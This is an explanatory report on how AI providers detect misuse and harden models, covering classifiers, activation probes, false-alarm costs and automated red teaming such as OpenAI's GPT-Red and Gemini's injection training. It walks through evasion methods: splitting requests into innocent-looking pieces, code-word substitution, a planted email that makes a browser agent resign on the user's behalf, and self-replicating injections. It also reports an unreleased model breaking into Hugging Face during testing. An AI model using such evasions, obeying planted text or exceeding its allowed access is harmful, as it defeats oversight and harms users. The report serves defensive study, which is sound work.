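Security went through a similar change in the 2000s, when tools such as Metasploit automated parts of hacking and people feared that anyone would be able to do it. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan recalls that defenders adopted the same tools and both sides came to treat them as standard. Tuncdogan expects the greatest danger during the transition, before defenders have adapted, and concludes that they can reduce most of the short-term risk by adopting AI quickly.

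Defenders have the most to gain from finding software flaws. Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. According to earlier research that RUSI cites, attackers could use a secret flaw for an average of 6.9 years after they found it. If software makers use AI to find the same flaws, attackers will lose the use of many of them much sooner.

There are signs that this is happening. In November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

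However, a patch protects only those who install it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. AI may therefore help a software maker with a good security team and harm a hospital that can't replace its old computers, so an average of the two effects would be of little use to either.

Tuncdogan's optimism also depends on repairs that last. A correct patch removes a flaw from a program, but a model trained against one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a reworded version. *The age of AI warfare*, a 2025 opinion piece in RCR Wireless, describes a related weakness. Defensive AI learns from past attacks, and there was little real-world data at the time on how autonomous AI attackers behave. Attacks by AI agents have since become more common, so defenders have more examples to learn from, but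 new models may attack in ways those examples don't cover.

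## How do automated detectors work, and how often are they wrong?

Automated detectors can look for attacks in the prompt, in the answer as the model writes it, or in the model's internal activity. They can also track an account's behaviour over days or weeks. Most are trained models themselves, so what they catch depends heavily on their training examples.

| What the detector reads | What it learns from | What it tends to miss |
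|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Harmful and harmless requests | Requests split into innocent-looking pieces |
| The answer | Harmful and harmless answers | Answers in code words that make sense only next to the prompt |
| Internal activity | Similar examples, run through the protected model | Inputs unlike the examples, such as much longer ones |
| An account over time | Past abuse and links between accounts | A first offence, or requests spread over many accounts |

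### Training examples from written rules

Real attacks are rare, and a new kind of attack has no past examples for a detector to learn from. Anthropic therefore wrote the rules first and generated examples from them, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. These rules form a "constitution", written in ordinary language, that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, it might prohibit instructions for making a nerve agent but allow an explanation of how doctors treat exposure to one.

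A language model then writes many examples for the categories, and software varies them so that the detector doesn't learn only one style of wording. The developer adds a large pool of harmless prompts and answers to limit false alarms. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

The 2025 system used two classifiers. One checked the prompt, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

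Attackers could also exploit the separation between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, which fooled a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Such disguises make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap between those scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

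Anthropic's 2026 system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This increased the computation required by half, so Anthropic looked for ways to reduce it. At each stage, Anthropic had testers try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

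| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the 2025 design again added about 23% to the computing needed to run the model, the production system adds less than 1%.

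The gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but about 12% of the time they would turn up one or none by chance. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the production system. Experts outside the testing programme found such attacks on the version with two classifiers in sequence, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

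Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that fall probably came from setting the threshold differently, because their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. They measured the 0.05% rate over a month when the production system ran silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Reading the model's internal activity

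As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one token, w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already calculated h. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations. Ball and colleagues' theorem on low-compute filters doesn't cover probes, because probes read the model's internals.

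An early study by Anthropic researchers, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model. Later probes did better, partly because of a change in training. A harmful conversation can begin exactly like a harmless one, so if the label covers the whole conversation, ordinary training teaches the probe to give the harmless beginning a high harm score. The newer method gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. It also averages the score over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger the detector.

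A probe trained this way on Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed when tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers. It nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged harmless science questions more often.

### Long prompts and long sessions

Google DeepMind found that a probe can work well on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They used mostly short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested the probes on prompts that contained whole code repositories. The harmless examples in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

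| How the detector reaches its score | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring single tokens, worst variant | 82.1% | 0% |
| Probe using the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Averaging token scores hides a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score finds the request, but in a text that long, some harmless token will often score high too. A short window avoids both problems, and Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that uses one for further experiments. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

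The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42%, twice as many as Flash. A text-reading model like Flash probably detects unfamiliar attacks better because it has learned from much more than examples of attacks.

Agents add another difficulty, because one session can contain harmless work, a harmful request, a refusal and more harmless work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides sessions into chunks and labels each one separately. Its probe, built for Reflection AI's Beam model, also keeps a running memory of the session. The probe was trained on more than a million chunks, which a language model had labelled by answering a fixed set of questions about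 the rules.

With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The probe was better mainly at finding where harm occurred within a session, as the two were almost level at recognising harmful sessions, at 94.1% and 92.6% respectively.

The comparison favours the probe, because Kimi K3 had no special training for this task. The test also left out chunks that the labelling model couldn't decide on, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The probe's results also depend heavily on the threshold. When Alfano and colleagues set it to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught only 65% of harmful chunks.

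To block harm instead of just recording it, a developer also needs the alarm to come in time. A late alarm may come after an agent has already deleted a file. In 795 of the 2,828 harmful sessions (28%), the probe's first alarm came after the first harmful chunk. In another 168, it raised no alarm.

### What a probe costs to run

A developer can run a probe in two ways, and *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that supports both. An inline probe can stop an answer before the next token, but the model may have to wait for it. A probe that runs alongside the model doesn't delay the answer, but it may raise an alarm too late to stop the answer. The developer also has to decide what happens if an inline probe takes too long. Letting the answer through gives attackers an opening, while blocking it means refusing a request because of a technical fault.

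Alfano and colleagues tested a probe with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a processor with the model, it cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on its own processor cut output by only 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four.

OpenAI reported that a related system adds much more to computing costs, about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its classifiers check the activations at every token for signs of dangerous conduct by the model itself, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI made them compulsory for its most capable training runs after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

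### Ten million conversations and a hundred attacks

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. The share of alarms that are real is

(attacks × catch rate) / (attacks × catch rate + harmless conversations × false positive rate)

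The detector flags 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about 105 innocent customers for each attacker.

Published false positive rates are often higher than 0.1%. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, which would mean 70,000 false alarms in 10 million such prompts. Anthropic's production system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, so it would refuse about 5,000 of 10 million exchanges. If 100 of the 10 million exchanges were attacks and the system caught them all, 98% of its refusals would be mistakes.

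The figure of 100 attacks is an assumption, because a provider cannot count the attacks it misses, and the real number may change from week to week. If attacks were a hundred times as common, almost half of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

### Adding a second check

A provider can improve these odds with a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens every conversation and a second detector that uses more compute examines the conversations the first one flags. If the second detector confirms 95% of the real attacks it receives and only 1% of the false alarms, about 90 attacks and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the alarms are real. The second detector examines only about 10,000 conversations instead of 10 million.

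This depends on the two detectors making mistakes independently. If both react to the same alarming words, the second may confirm half of the false alarms instead of 1%. About 5,000 innocent conversations would then still be flagged, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. Two detectors trained on the same examples are especially likely to share mistakes.

In this design, it does less damage if both detectors miss the same attacks. If the second detector would miss only attacks that the first has already missed, it confirms all 95 that reach it. It can't recover the other five because it never receives them.

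In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first built a defence in which a classifier decided which prompts needed protection. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. They then removed the classifier and applied the protection to every prompt.

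The usual remedy is to make the first detector, which uses little compute, very sensitive, since a flag at that stage only triggers a closer look. In Anthropic's production system, a linear probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why the combination worked better than either detector alone. The probe uses activations and the classifier uses text, so their evidence differs even when they are trained on the same examples.

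OpenAI has used a different first stage for biological risks, a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation concerns biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then looks for harm. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, so the first stage may miss fewer harmful requests. However, it also sends harmless conversations, such as those about biology homework, to the second stage, and it can still miss a request disguised as another subject.

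In Google DeepMind's cascade, the probe passes prompts that score very low and flags those that score very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash examines only the prompts in between. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone. One version did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because Flash began to reverse the probe's correct classifications.

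### Watching an account over time

Some misuse becomes visible only across several conversations. For its Astra models, OpenAI combines classifiers and the model's own refusals with offline detection, which doesn't have to decide before the user receives an answer. Offline software can compare many conversations and can also find links between accounts, as Anthropic did when it traced distillation campaigns.

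Developers have published much less about the accuracy of this kind of monitoring, but a calculation shows its appeal. Suppose a weak detector catches only 30% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and the provider reviews any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations. An attacker whose 20 conversations are all harmful would have about a 96% chance of being reviewed. An ordinary user whose conversations are all harmless would have about a one-in-a-million chance.

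The result is much worse for people whose work resembles an attack. If the detector wrongly flags 5.7% of a security researcher's conversations, that researcher has about a 10% chance of reaching three flags in 20 conversations. Repeated flags may be the same mistake repeated, which would make them weaker evidence than they appear. An attacker can also avoid reaching three flags on any account by spreading 20 harmful conversations across 20 accounts, unless the provider connects them.

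### Who pays for false alarms?

False alarms mostly affect people with a good reason to ask about dangerous subjects. The table compares how often detectors flagged ordinary coding work and harmless questions about security. Alfano and colleagues tested Reflection AI's probe and Kimi K3, and Kramár and colleagues tested the other two detectors on different data.

| Detector | Ordinary coding work flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
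|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 0.56% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K3, reading the text | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 14.1% |

Every detector flagged the security questions at least nine times as often as ordinary coding. Developers partly choose this outcome when they set a detector's thresholds. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless security question. This weighting is reasonable for a product with many ordinary users, but it means security researchers experience more of the errors.

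An average refusal rate does not show whether refusals fall mostly on a few users. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 requests a day would be refused about once in 100 days. But if all the refusals fell on the 1% of users who work in sensitive fields, and they also sent 20 requests a day each, each of them would be refused about once a day. Biologists could be in this position, given that Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifier did.

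Longer agent sessions give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of steps, independently of one another, a 500-step session would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, which could interrupt hours of work. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in certain sessions, so fewer sessions are affected. Reflection AI's probe flagged only 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, even though some ran to about a million tokens.

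Adding more protection can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Bayoumi and colleagues tested their final defence, which adds warnings to each prompt and has the model review its own answer, on 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. False refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on a Qwen model and from 8.0% to 25.6% on a Llama model. Both models are small and several years behind the best, so current systems may do better.

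Some detectors can tell alarming words from harmful intent. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless prompts at each layer of the model. Harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. On Llama 2, an old model with 7 billion parameters, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. But it flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, which would be about 500,000 a day for the provider with 10 million daily conversations.

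A provider can reduce the harm by responding to a flag with something milder than a refusal. Alfano and colleagues suggest steering the model towards a safe answer and letting the session continue once the score falls. This works only if the detector stops flagging once the harmful part ends, and their probe still flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions. Some of those flags may have been correct, because many of the chunks looked harmful when the researchers read them.

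Providers can also relax the checks for people they have vetted. When OpenAI announced Astra's release, it reserved the model's strongest cyber capabilities for a limited group of testers, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Vetting lets the detector use information about who is asking, which isn't in the prompt. It doesn't help hospital security teams or independent researchers who haven't been approved, because their questions look the same to the detector as before.

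## Can AI find a model's weaknesses and repair them before attackers do?

Besides using detectors to recognise attacks as they arrive, a developer can have software attack the model in advance (automated red teaming) and then train the model on the attacks that worked (adversarial training). *PIPETTE* (2026) describes this pairing as common practice in industry and research, because people can't write enough attacks by hand. Once the developer releases the retrained model, the search starts again. This loop makes the model safer only if it learns to resist more than the attacks the search found.

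### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas, a browser OpenAI released in October 2025, has an agent mode in which the model reads web pages, clicks and types for the user. Outside researchers found a prompt injection within days, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*, and Gartner analysts told companies to ban AI browsers. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company looks for such attacks itself.

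The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. It writes text meant to make the browser agent do something harmful, such as send an email or transfer money. It can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, often several times. Reinforcement learning works well here because the reward can depend on the final outcome alone, even when an attack takes the agent dozens of steps.

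In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted in a user's inbox an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent opened the planted email, treated its instructions as the user's, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, focusing on attacks that currently work, and has already released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to find and close gaps outside the model, such as in monitoring or in the safety instructions that accompany a prompt. It can imitate new techniques from real attacks in the same process.

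OpenAI says its attacker found strategies that had appeared neither in its human red teaming nor in outside reports. But its post demonstrates only one attack and doesn't give the number of new strategies. It also omits the success rate before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much the update helped. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* points out that the NCSC had given much the same warning earlier that month. OpenAI aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

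### What retraining did for Gemini

Seven months earlier, Google DeepMind had published figures for a similar loop, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Each test conversation contained an invented secret, such as a passport number. Gemini then opened an email or calendar entry with planted text, and the attack succeeded if Gemini sent the secret to the attacker. Finding a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 without defences cost less than $10.

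To train Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind used software to turn successful attacks into many thousands of new ones. It paired each with a safe answer, in which the model did what the user had asked and ignored the planted text. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, to test whether resistance would carry over from one to the other. Shi and colleagues then reran three search methods from scratch against the new model. The table shows how often the best text from each method succeeded on conversations that the method hadn't used in its search.

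| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Rewriting with a critic model | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Tree search over rewrites | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

The average fall is 47 percentage points, but the random-token attack accounts for most of it. For the two methods that write ordinary sentences, the average fall is about 29 points, and tree search still almost always succeeded with the calendar tool. Tree search also needed fewer queries to find its best text: 2,160 against Gemini 2.5, compared with 2,700 (email) and 4,320 (calendar) against Gemini 2.0. The two models also differ in general ability, so the table can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater ability partly explains why the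 fall was smaller for attacks in ordinary language.

Shi and colleagues also replayed attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate of these unchanged attacks fell from 92% to 18%, and they write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. A developer who tests each new model only on old attacks will also overestimate its robustness.

In the calendar test, a warning did more than retraining. When the prompt ended with an instruction not to reveal private information, tree search succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0. With both the warning and the retrained model, the rate was 6.2%. The warning could get in the way of users who want their assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning would work less well against attacks more complex than the single-step ones they tested.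 Even so, the result supports OpenAI's practice of changing the safeguards along with the model.

Retraining didn't noticeably reduce Gemini's usefulness. That matters because earlier research had often found that adversarial training makes models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks.

### Responding after one example

No search will find every attack before release, so the damage also depends on how quickly a developer responds. Roughly,

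successful attacks before the fix = attempts per day × success rate × days until the fix

Halving the response time therefore helps as much as halving the success rate.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples of a jailbreak strategy a developer needs to defend against it. They used six strategies to attack three language models, each with a classifier that screened its prompts. For the defence, they gave another language model one successful example of each strategy, and it wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy with different harmful requests. They then trained the classifier on these imitations.

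The success rate of new attacks fell more than 240-fold when they used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold when they used altered versions of the strategies. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it trained with the full set of imitations. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues also tested four other methods, including automatically written text filters, which worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on altered ones.

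Updating a small classifier is a useful stopgap because the developer doesn't have to retrain the main model. But the experiment assumed that a later check would reveal which attacks had succeeded. The researchers also fixed the altered versions in advance, so nobody tried to get around the updated classifier.

Peng and colleagues think rapid response is most suitable when each failure does little harm, for example when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do anything dangerous. Agents often don't meet this condition. One successful attack was enough to send the resignation letter, and a fix the next day would not have helped the user.

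### GPT-Red

OpenAI published a stronger version of its loop in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that started as GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. OpenAI trained the attacking model with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model.

GPT-Red trained alongside a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward when an injection worked, and a defender earned one when it resisted the injection and finished the user's task. If defenders hadn't had to finish the task, they could have earned rewards by refusing everything. Automatic checks rejected attacks that changed something a real attacker couldn't control, such as the user's settings file.

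OpenAI tested GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Training explains only part of this gap, because GPT-Red could also try out draft attacks on the target. The ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans without this ability and did much better with it. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

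The attacks also worked outside simulations. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red attacked the agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and reported several results.

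| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the contest scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Injections that people had written for the contest | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, unfamiliar datasets and coding tasks, all kept out of training | The model withstood between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

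The perfect score on human attacks is less impressive than it looks, because people wrote those attacks against older models. As with Gemini, replaying old attacks makes a model look more secure than it is. The last row is the best guide to how the model handles new attacks. Grading errors keep some of these scores below 100% for any model, but they are unlikely to explain a shortfall of almost half. Ordinary attackers may succeed less often, though, because OpenAI reserved the strongest attacks for this test and trained only on the weaker half.

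The Decoder notes that about 3.8% of the stronger injections still succeed. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that develop over several turns, so GPT-5.6 learned less about these from it.

### Many attacks, few techniques

A search for attacks can produce thousands of successes that all depend on the same trick. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training agents on more of the discovered attacks left them easier to hijack. A larger collection of attacks therefore does not always make better training data.

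Developers score an attacker by its success rate, which encourages it to repeat whatever works. Suppose one attacker has a single technique that works 90% of the time, and another has ten that each work 50% of the time. The first scores higher, but a defender can learn far more from the second. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore argues that developers should also count how many different techniques succeed. Some recent methods reward attackers for using new wording, according to *PIPETTE*, but a reworded attack can still rely on an old technique.

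OpenAI had the same problem with early versions of GPT-Red, which often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they trained against a single defender. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses helped, because an attack that beat one often failed against another.

Even a varied search covers only the goals that people give it. In June 2026, while using GPT-Red in the training of GPT-5.6, OpenAI found injections that copy themselves into an agent's own emails and files, like a computer worm. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had given the attacker an additional goal of making the agent repeat the injection where others could read it. The software found ways to do this, but people had to think of looking for it. The attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) improved even on goals that were absent from its training, which helps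 somewhat, but someone still has to state each new goal.

OpenAI disclosed the self-replicating injections on September 25, about three months after finding them, and said it would train future models against them. The company had seen them only in simulations. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that outside commentators advise companies to limit which agents can write to shared files or send messages, which companies can do without waiting for the next model.

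### Does the defender search better than the attacker?

OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of attackers by using its computing power, its access to its models' internals and its knowledge of its own defences. It can also train an AI attacker against a new model before anyone outside the company has used that model.

Access to reasoning records may make an attacker's search more efficient. An outsider whose injection fails may learn only that the agent ignored it. OpenAI's attacker can find out whether the agent overlooked the text, recognised it as an attack, or followed it for a few steps and then stopped. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of its attacker with and without these records. In the Gemini tests, tree search had the highest success rate in every case in the table, even though it used only the model's answers and the other two methods also used the probabilities behind them.

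Outsiders also manage with few attempts. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built an attacking system at Pennsylvania State University that collects strategies which worked on some models and applies them to others. With about ten queries per case, it achieved these success rates on two benchmarks:

| Target | AgentDojo | IPIArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 76.2% |
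| GPT-5.1 | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 42.9% |

Google had trained the Gemini 2.5 generation against its own automated attacks. Shi and colleagues warned that they had used the same search methods in training and testing, so they couldn't say how well the training would work against other methods. The high rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that much of the protection didn't carry over, although Shi and colleagues' own figures were for the smaller Flash model. All three targets date from 2025, and GPT-5.1 came out before OpenAI began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The table therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-Red's training works.

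Computing power gives the developer a clearer advantage. Few attackers could afford a training run the size of GPT-Red's, and the developer can spread the cost over every user of the model. But an attacker needs only one technique that the developer missed.

New models give OpenAI a temporary head start. It can use its latest model as an attacker before release, but afterwards outsiders can use it too, subject to its safeguards. People who can alter a model's weights can go further, since the April 2026 work on general-purpose attackers turned a model with ordinary safety training into an effective attacker. OpenAI restricts GPT-Red to internal use to keep its abilities away from criminals (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

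Outside testers still find things that developers miss. According to OpenAI, the UK's AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on the company's systems, which led to changes in products, policy enforcement and classifier training. Automated searches found some of the jailbreaks, and people found others. Public contests add more testers. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes.

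### What would show that the loop is converging?

If the loop is working, a new attacker with a fixed budget should succeed less often against each release, while the model remains as useful as before. OpenAI's results partly show this. GPT-Red's success rate in the contest scenarios fell with every model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability or increase in unnecessary refusals. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so its result partly reflects how well it learned to resist that particular attacker. Testing each release with an attacker that had no part in the training would provide better evidence, particularly if outsiders ran the tests.

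Developers could also estimate how much their search misses by comparing its findings with those of outside testers. If outsiders found 20 techniques that worked on a model before its repair, and the developer's search had already found 18 of them, the search would cover roughly 90% of what such testers can find. The true share would be lower if the search and the testers tended to find the same easy attacks. OpenAI's Atlas post instead reports attacks that the software found and people didn't, which is evidence that the search is useful but not that it is nearly complete.

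Finding a new attack should also take more effort, even with the most efficient method available. In the Gemini tests, however, tree search needed fewer queries against the newer model. A model should resist unfamiliar attacks almost as well as familiar ones, too. GPT-5.6 had almost no failures on GPT-Red's direct injections but still had many on the attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training.

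A low attack success rate on today's products could rise again when developers add tools, because each tool gives attackers new places to plant text. Developers would therefore have to repeat these tests with each new feature, and publish when they found each class of attack and when a fix reached users. CBINEWS gives the month when the self-replicating injections were discovered but no date for a fix.

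## Do the defences hold when attackers adapt?

Replayed attacks made Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.6 look more secure than they were. Any test on a fixed list of known attacks has this problem, partly because the defence's designers may have studied the same list and because each attack gets only one try. An adaptive attacker observes the defence and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, and some that let through only about 1% of attacks in fixed tests let through more than 95% from adaptive attackers.

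A fair test therefore has to specify:

- what the attacker knows, which may be only the model's answers, the rules of the defence, or the weights of both the model and the detector
- how many tries the attacker gets at each goal
- how much computing power the attacker can use
- what the attacker learns from a failed try, from a bare refusal to a full explanation of the alarm

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used software to attack two Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that the software revised over several rounds. The institute counted an attack as successful when at least two of its three judge models agreed that it was. For a later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak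 Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), it required agreement from at least four of five judges.

### Ten attempts instead of one

Bayoumi and colleagues ran both kinds of test on two small open models, with 300 harmful requests. One defence adds a safety reminder to the prompt. Another, called spotlighting, marks the user's text as data. The layered defence uses both and has the model review its answer, without seeing the original prompt, before releasing it. In the adaptive test, a second small model wrote up to ten prompts per request and read the reply to each before writing the next.

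| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed test | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed test | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the fixed test showed no clear difference between the reminder and spotlighting. When attackers had ten attempts, spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the reminder, so a developer who relied on the fixed test might have chosen the weaker defence.

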